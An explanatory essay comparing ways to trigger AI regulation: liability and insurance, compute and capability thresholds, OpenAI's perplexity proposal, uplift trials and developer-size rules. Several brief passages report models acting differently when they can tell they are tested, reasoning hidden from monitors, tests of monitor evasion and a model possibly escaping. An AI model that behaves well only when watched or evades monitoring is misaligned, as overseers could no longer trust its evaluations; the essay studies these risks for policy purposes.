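Even if victims could prove causation perfectly, liability would give a company little reason to prevent a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this problem among several distortions that can lead firms to take too little care.

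Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance would save society $500 million a year in expected harm but save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

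Compulsory insurance can change that calculation. If the developer must insure against $200 billion of damage, a premium equal to the expected claims would be $200 million a year. Installing the safeguard would halve the premium, saving $100 million on top of the $25 million reduction in the developer's own expected loss. The safeguard would then be worth buying, even though the policy covers only a fifth of the possible damage.

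The result depends on the insurer noticing the safeguard and lowering the premium. Otherwise insurance could make matters worse by protecting the developer from the cost of its carelessness. Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm by monitoring customers, setting conditions for cover and funding safety research, but documents cases where they have failed to. The paper recommends a carefully designed mandate focused on catastrophic risks, ideally with a specialised insurer jointly owned by the developers. It would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

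Trout works for a company that insures AI but did not fund the research. The paper also finds that this approach works best with no-fault liability, exclusive liability or both. No-fault liability would avoid disputes about the missing safeguard, and exclusive liability would make one party responsible for the whole loss. Neither rule would make it easier to trace a pandemic to a particular model.

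Some proposals would instead protect developers from lawsuits. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their practices. Audits and disclosure could reveal dangers before anyone is harmed, which a lawsuit normally cannot do. But immunity would weaken a company's financial incentive to take care beyond what the auditors check, and victims might have to bear their own losses.

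Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. In the example of the uninsured developer, about $950 million of the expected annual harm is beyond what the developer could pay. If such an accident happened once every five years on average, punitive damages of about $5 billion each time would make the developer bear that cost while it could still afford to.

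American constitutional law would make such awards difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If the accident did $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times as large. If the accident harmed nobody, there would usually be no claimant.

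## Compute and capability thresholds compared with counterfactual triggers

Regulators can apply compute and capability thresholds sooner than counterfactual triggers because they don't have to estimate what would have happened without the system. A lawsuit over what an AI system caused can last for years, and a large uplift trial can take months. But these thresholds can cover a model that changes nothing and miss one that does harm.

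### Counting training operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training text:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a fifth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

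An inspector can check the compute figure against the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. California's SB 53 makes its threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot rebut it. The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. It also covers developers who have started training and intend to use that much compute, so they know whether they are covered before the model exists.

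SB 53 also limits its heavier duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training but had no revenue would have to provide little more than a basic report on each new model and reports of serious incidents.

### What a compute threshold misses

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as an example of what the threshold missed. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

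The figures include reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so counts of models above a threshold rely on estimates. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and the number has probably grown a lot since. The number above 10²⁶ is smaller and less certain, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that estimating a model's training compute from its performance can be misleading.

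More efficient training weakens any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched next year by one that takes 4 × 10²⁵, and in three years by one below the EU's threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵, which would postpone the problem but not solve it.

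Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, widens the gap. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. SB 53 does not mention the compute that went into the larger model. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating text takes little compute. If the larger model has a trillion parameters and writes a trillion tokens, that adds about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which keeps the total under a third of the EU's threshold.

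Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and the user can recognise a correct answer. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 87%, while the training compute stays the same.

### Capability tests as triggers

The simplest capability threshold is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A rule with a 95% threshold would never apply, and one with a 60% threshold would soon have applied to almost every leading model.

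An index that combines many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark because its makers can add harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Anthropic's own version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, most of those benchmarks are internal and the scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A regulator that relied on such an index would need its own tests or access to the company's.

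A threshold based on comparison with experts is easy to understand, but the result depends on who the experts are and how much time they have. In the virology tests described earlier, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices using models had hours.

A model's time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post, objects that longer tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge, so the measure mixes the ability to sustain long work with skill in programming and machine learning. A model could have a long time horizon in software and still be unable to work out why a cell culture died.

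A bigger problem is that a test measures only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of a talk by OpenAI's Noam Brown, identifies a gap in companies' pre-release tests, which do not fully account for the computation used when a model runs. A tester who measures single attempts would record a 2% success rate for the model in the earlier example, although a user who kept trying could succeed 87% of the time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them.

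Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic audited four models that went through the later stages of training together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored best for alignment but also showed the most awareness of being tested. Its good behaviour in the audit may therefore be weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere.

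*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing companies' loosely worded thresholds with standard lists of "precursory capabilities". These are smaller skills a model must have to perform the dangerous task, so they are but-for conditions inside the model. Testers could check them one by one, and outsiders could see more easily whether a company had kept its promise. But the list could miss a route to the harm that nobody had thought of.

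An uplift trial can provide evidence for either kind of trigger. A capability threshold requires only the results from the group with the model, while a counterfactual trigger also requires those from the group without it.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity as a yardstick, which developers can measure before they finish training a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better predictions. If a model always gives the token that comes next a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If it always gives that token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

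Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's own losses and argued for using perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

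OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects gains in efficiency. A METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason. Perplexity also saturates more slowly than an ordinary benchmark.

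Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table uses the OpenAI losses and Anthropic capability scores from Kaplan's article, as reported by 机器之心.

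| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers do not pay for a low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite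 because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z. Auditors would notice this change but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's audit, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest of the four models to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak support, since the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. OpenAI worries, conversely, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

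Losses reported by different companies are not comparable either, because they depend on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the two models score similarly on Anthropic's capability index, at 179.4 and 176.4. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test text.

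They support the proposal but prefer other ways to slow development. Under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and progress could jump if the limit were relaxed or someone stole the methods. Post-training alone may also be enough to build an AI researcher better than any human.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these again requires a counterfactual, an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. METR tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic and estimated that the pace of research had doubled by October 2026, probably mainly because of AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the plausible range ran from a 30% increase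 to a tripling. Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between safety research and work on capabilities.

### The four kinds side by side

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Counterfactual trigger | Aggregate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the harm | Distant | Closer | Closest | Close to total losses, but ignores their cause |
| When the answer is known | Before training ends | Once the model exists | Months or years later | Usually within weeks |
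| Cost | Low | Medium | High | Almost none |
| Who holds the data | Developer | Developer and invited testers | Developers, employers or nobody | Government |
| Ease of gaming | Medium | Medium | Easy | Hard |
| Typical error | Misses small, efficient models | Misses hidden abilities and covers models that add nothing | Misses effects that nobody can prove | Misses local losses and responds to ordinary recessions |

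Amazon's weapons study illustrates the order of the first three. The model passed a capability test for all four types of weapon but produced a material uplift for only one, and training compute would not have distinguished between the four types. An unemployment rate measures a real loss regardless of its cause.

Compute thresholds can be applied much sooner than counterfactual triggers. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans. The results of the biggest laboratory trial of uplift came out six months after it ended, and even the fastest estimates of AI's effect on employment take about two months. By comparison, governments typically publish a month's unemployment rate early in the next month.

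Costs follow a similar order. The compute formula needs two numbers, and capability tests need specialists and computing time but no control group. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. A rule based on unemployment uses a survey that the government already pays for.

Outsiders need the developer's help to apply any trigger except the aggregate one. A compute threshold depends on figures that companies normally keep secret, although an inspector can check them against the company's chips and electricity bills. Capability results often come from the company's own tests. The evidence for a counterfactual trigger may be in an employer's private plans or, for jobs that nobody advertised, may hardly exist.

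Counterfactual triggers are the easiest to game because a company can change the result without changing the model. It can choose a rival's model as the baseline, recruit participants whom the model is unlikely to help, or leave a box on a layoff notice blank. A developer can legally avoid a compute threshold by training more efficiently or distilling a larger model, but this takes skill. It can stay below a capability threshold by testing the model poorly, but a model that actually performs worse will also sell worse. A trigger based on the national unemployment rate is harder to game because no single firm can move the rate by much.

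Because of these differences, the triggers make different errors. California's compute threshold has missed some of Anthropic's leading models, and one badly run test can leave a dangerous ability undetected. Even the largest laboratory trial of uplift could easily have missed a doubling, and an aggregate trigger would miss the closure of a small town's main office.

### One small model under every rule

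Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue distils a model from a much larger one. Training takes 9 × 10²³ operations, and generating the training text takes another 2 × 10²⁴. The new model is mediocre at most things but very good at virology. In a trial, 10% of novices complete a test task with the internet alone and 30% with the model. With a model that a competitor released a month earlier, 30% also succeed.

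| Rule | Does it catch the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's 10²⁶ threshold | No | Too little training compute |
| EU's 10²⁵ threshold | No | Still too low with the synthetic data included |
| Perplexity limit | Probably not | A small model usually predicts general text less well |
| Capability test in virology | Yes | If the testers bring out the ability |
| General capability index | Probably not | Weak results elsewhere lower the score |
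| Uplift over novices without AI | Yes | 20 points |
| Uplift over the competitor's model | No | 0 points |
| Unemployment rate | No | The harm is not a loss of jobs |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | The start-up is too small |
| Liability | Perhaps, after an attack | The causation test matters, and the start-up may be unable to pay |

Only a test in the right field or a comparison with people who have no AI would reliably catch the model before release, and somebody would have to decide to run it. A safety framework would not help if the start-up has never written one, and SB 53's broad definition of catastrophic risk would not matter because the compute threshold already excludes the model. The EU could designate the model on other grounds, but regulators would first have to notice it.

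The competitor's release changes only the comparison with rival models and the liability case. In court, the start-up could argue that an attacker would have used the competitor's model instead. That argument defeats a claim based on but-for causation, but not one based on Richard Wright's test.

### Combining the triggers

A rule can use a trigger that is easy to check to decide which models should face one that takes more work. Compute would determine which models undergo capability tests, and the results would determine which models need duties such as better security and misuse filters. Regulators would relax or tighten those duties based on counterfactual evidence, and liability would cover harms that the earlier stages had missed.

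Using a compute threshold and capability tests to decide which models need a trial could save a lot of money. If developers released 200 models a year, giving each one a $1.9 million trial would cost $380 million. If a compute threshold narrowed these to 40 models, capability tests at $100,000 each would cost $4 million. If five of those models then needed a trial, the trials would cost $9.5 million, bringing the total to $13.5 million.

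But every stage can miss dangerous models. If a compute threshold catches 80% of them and capability tests independently catch 80%, a rule that requires both catches only 64%, while a rule that requires either catches 96%. The second rule also flags more harmless models. If each condition independently flags 10% of them, requiring both flags 1% and requiring either flags 19%. Requiring both is therefore reasonable for expensive duties, but an inexpensive duty, such as taking a short test, should apply more widely.

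A law could catch the small virology model by requiring a short test in dangerous fields for any model distilled from one above the compute threshold. Honest developers could comply easily, but others might conceal whose outputs they had trained on. Some would not know, because web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text.

#### Using counterfactual evidence to change duties

Suppose a model passes a capability threshold, but its developer believes it adds little to what people can already do. The developer could ask for lighter duties if a trial ruled out an uplift of more than 5 percentage points. The baseline should be fixed and exclude rival models. Otherwise, risk creep would weaken the duties over time. As calculated earlier, such a trial could need about 300 people in each group even if the model added nothing. At the laboratory trial's cost per person, it would cost roughly $7.5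 million, and the model might be out of date before the results arrived.

Counterfactual evidence is therefore more practical for adjusting the duties of a whole class of models. If several trials found that models of a certain strength did not help novices with chemical weapons, a regulator could raise the capability threshold for all of them. It could lower the threshold if later trials or real incidents showed that models helped novices more than expected. Because the evidence would describe older models, a regulator should be quicker to tighten a rule than to relax it.

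Liability does not depend on a list of covered models, so it would reach the start-up, but a company with $40 million in revenue could pay only a tiny part of the cost of an epidemic. Compulsory insurance would help if the requirement applied to small developers and insurers based premiums on capability tests.

SB 53 already combines several of these triggers. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update who and what the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition applies to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. Counterfactual triggers do badly on all three, so the department is more likely to recommend changing the numerical thresholds or adding other measurable conditions than adding a counterfactual trigger.

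### Regulating the developer instead

Another option is to regulate developers above a certain size, regardless of their individual models. The trigger could be revenue, research spending, or total computing power used in a year. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for this approach. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations for one training run, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and synthetic data. A company that did 30 training runs of 5 × 10²⁵ operations each would stay below California's threshold on every run but use 15 times that amount in total.

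Size thresholds also suit risks that arise before release. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. A rule that applies only from release would come too late if such a model escaped or sped up research inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Most of these figures describe a company's operations and would be hard to assign to one model.

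A large company can also afford to comply, and an accountant can check last year's revenue or spending. Of the two, only a spending trigger would cover a start-up that had spent $2 billion but sold nothing. A law can count affiliates together, as SB 53 does, to stop companies from splitting up to stay under the threshold.

The main objection is that danger does not always follow size. A spending threshold could cover a bank that trains large fraud-detection models but exempt the small virology developer. It would also miss a group abroad that releases a powerful model for anyone to download. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

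A law could combine the two approaches by making large developers responsible for how they run their research and requiring a short test of any developer's model in the most dangerous fields. Small developers would object to the cost of the test, and the regulator would still have to find them.
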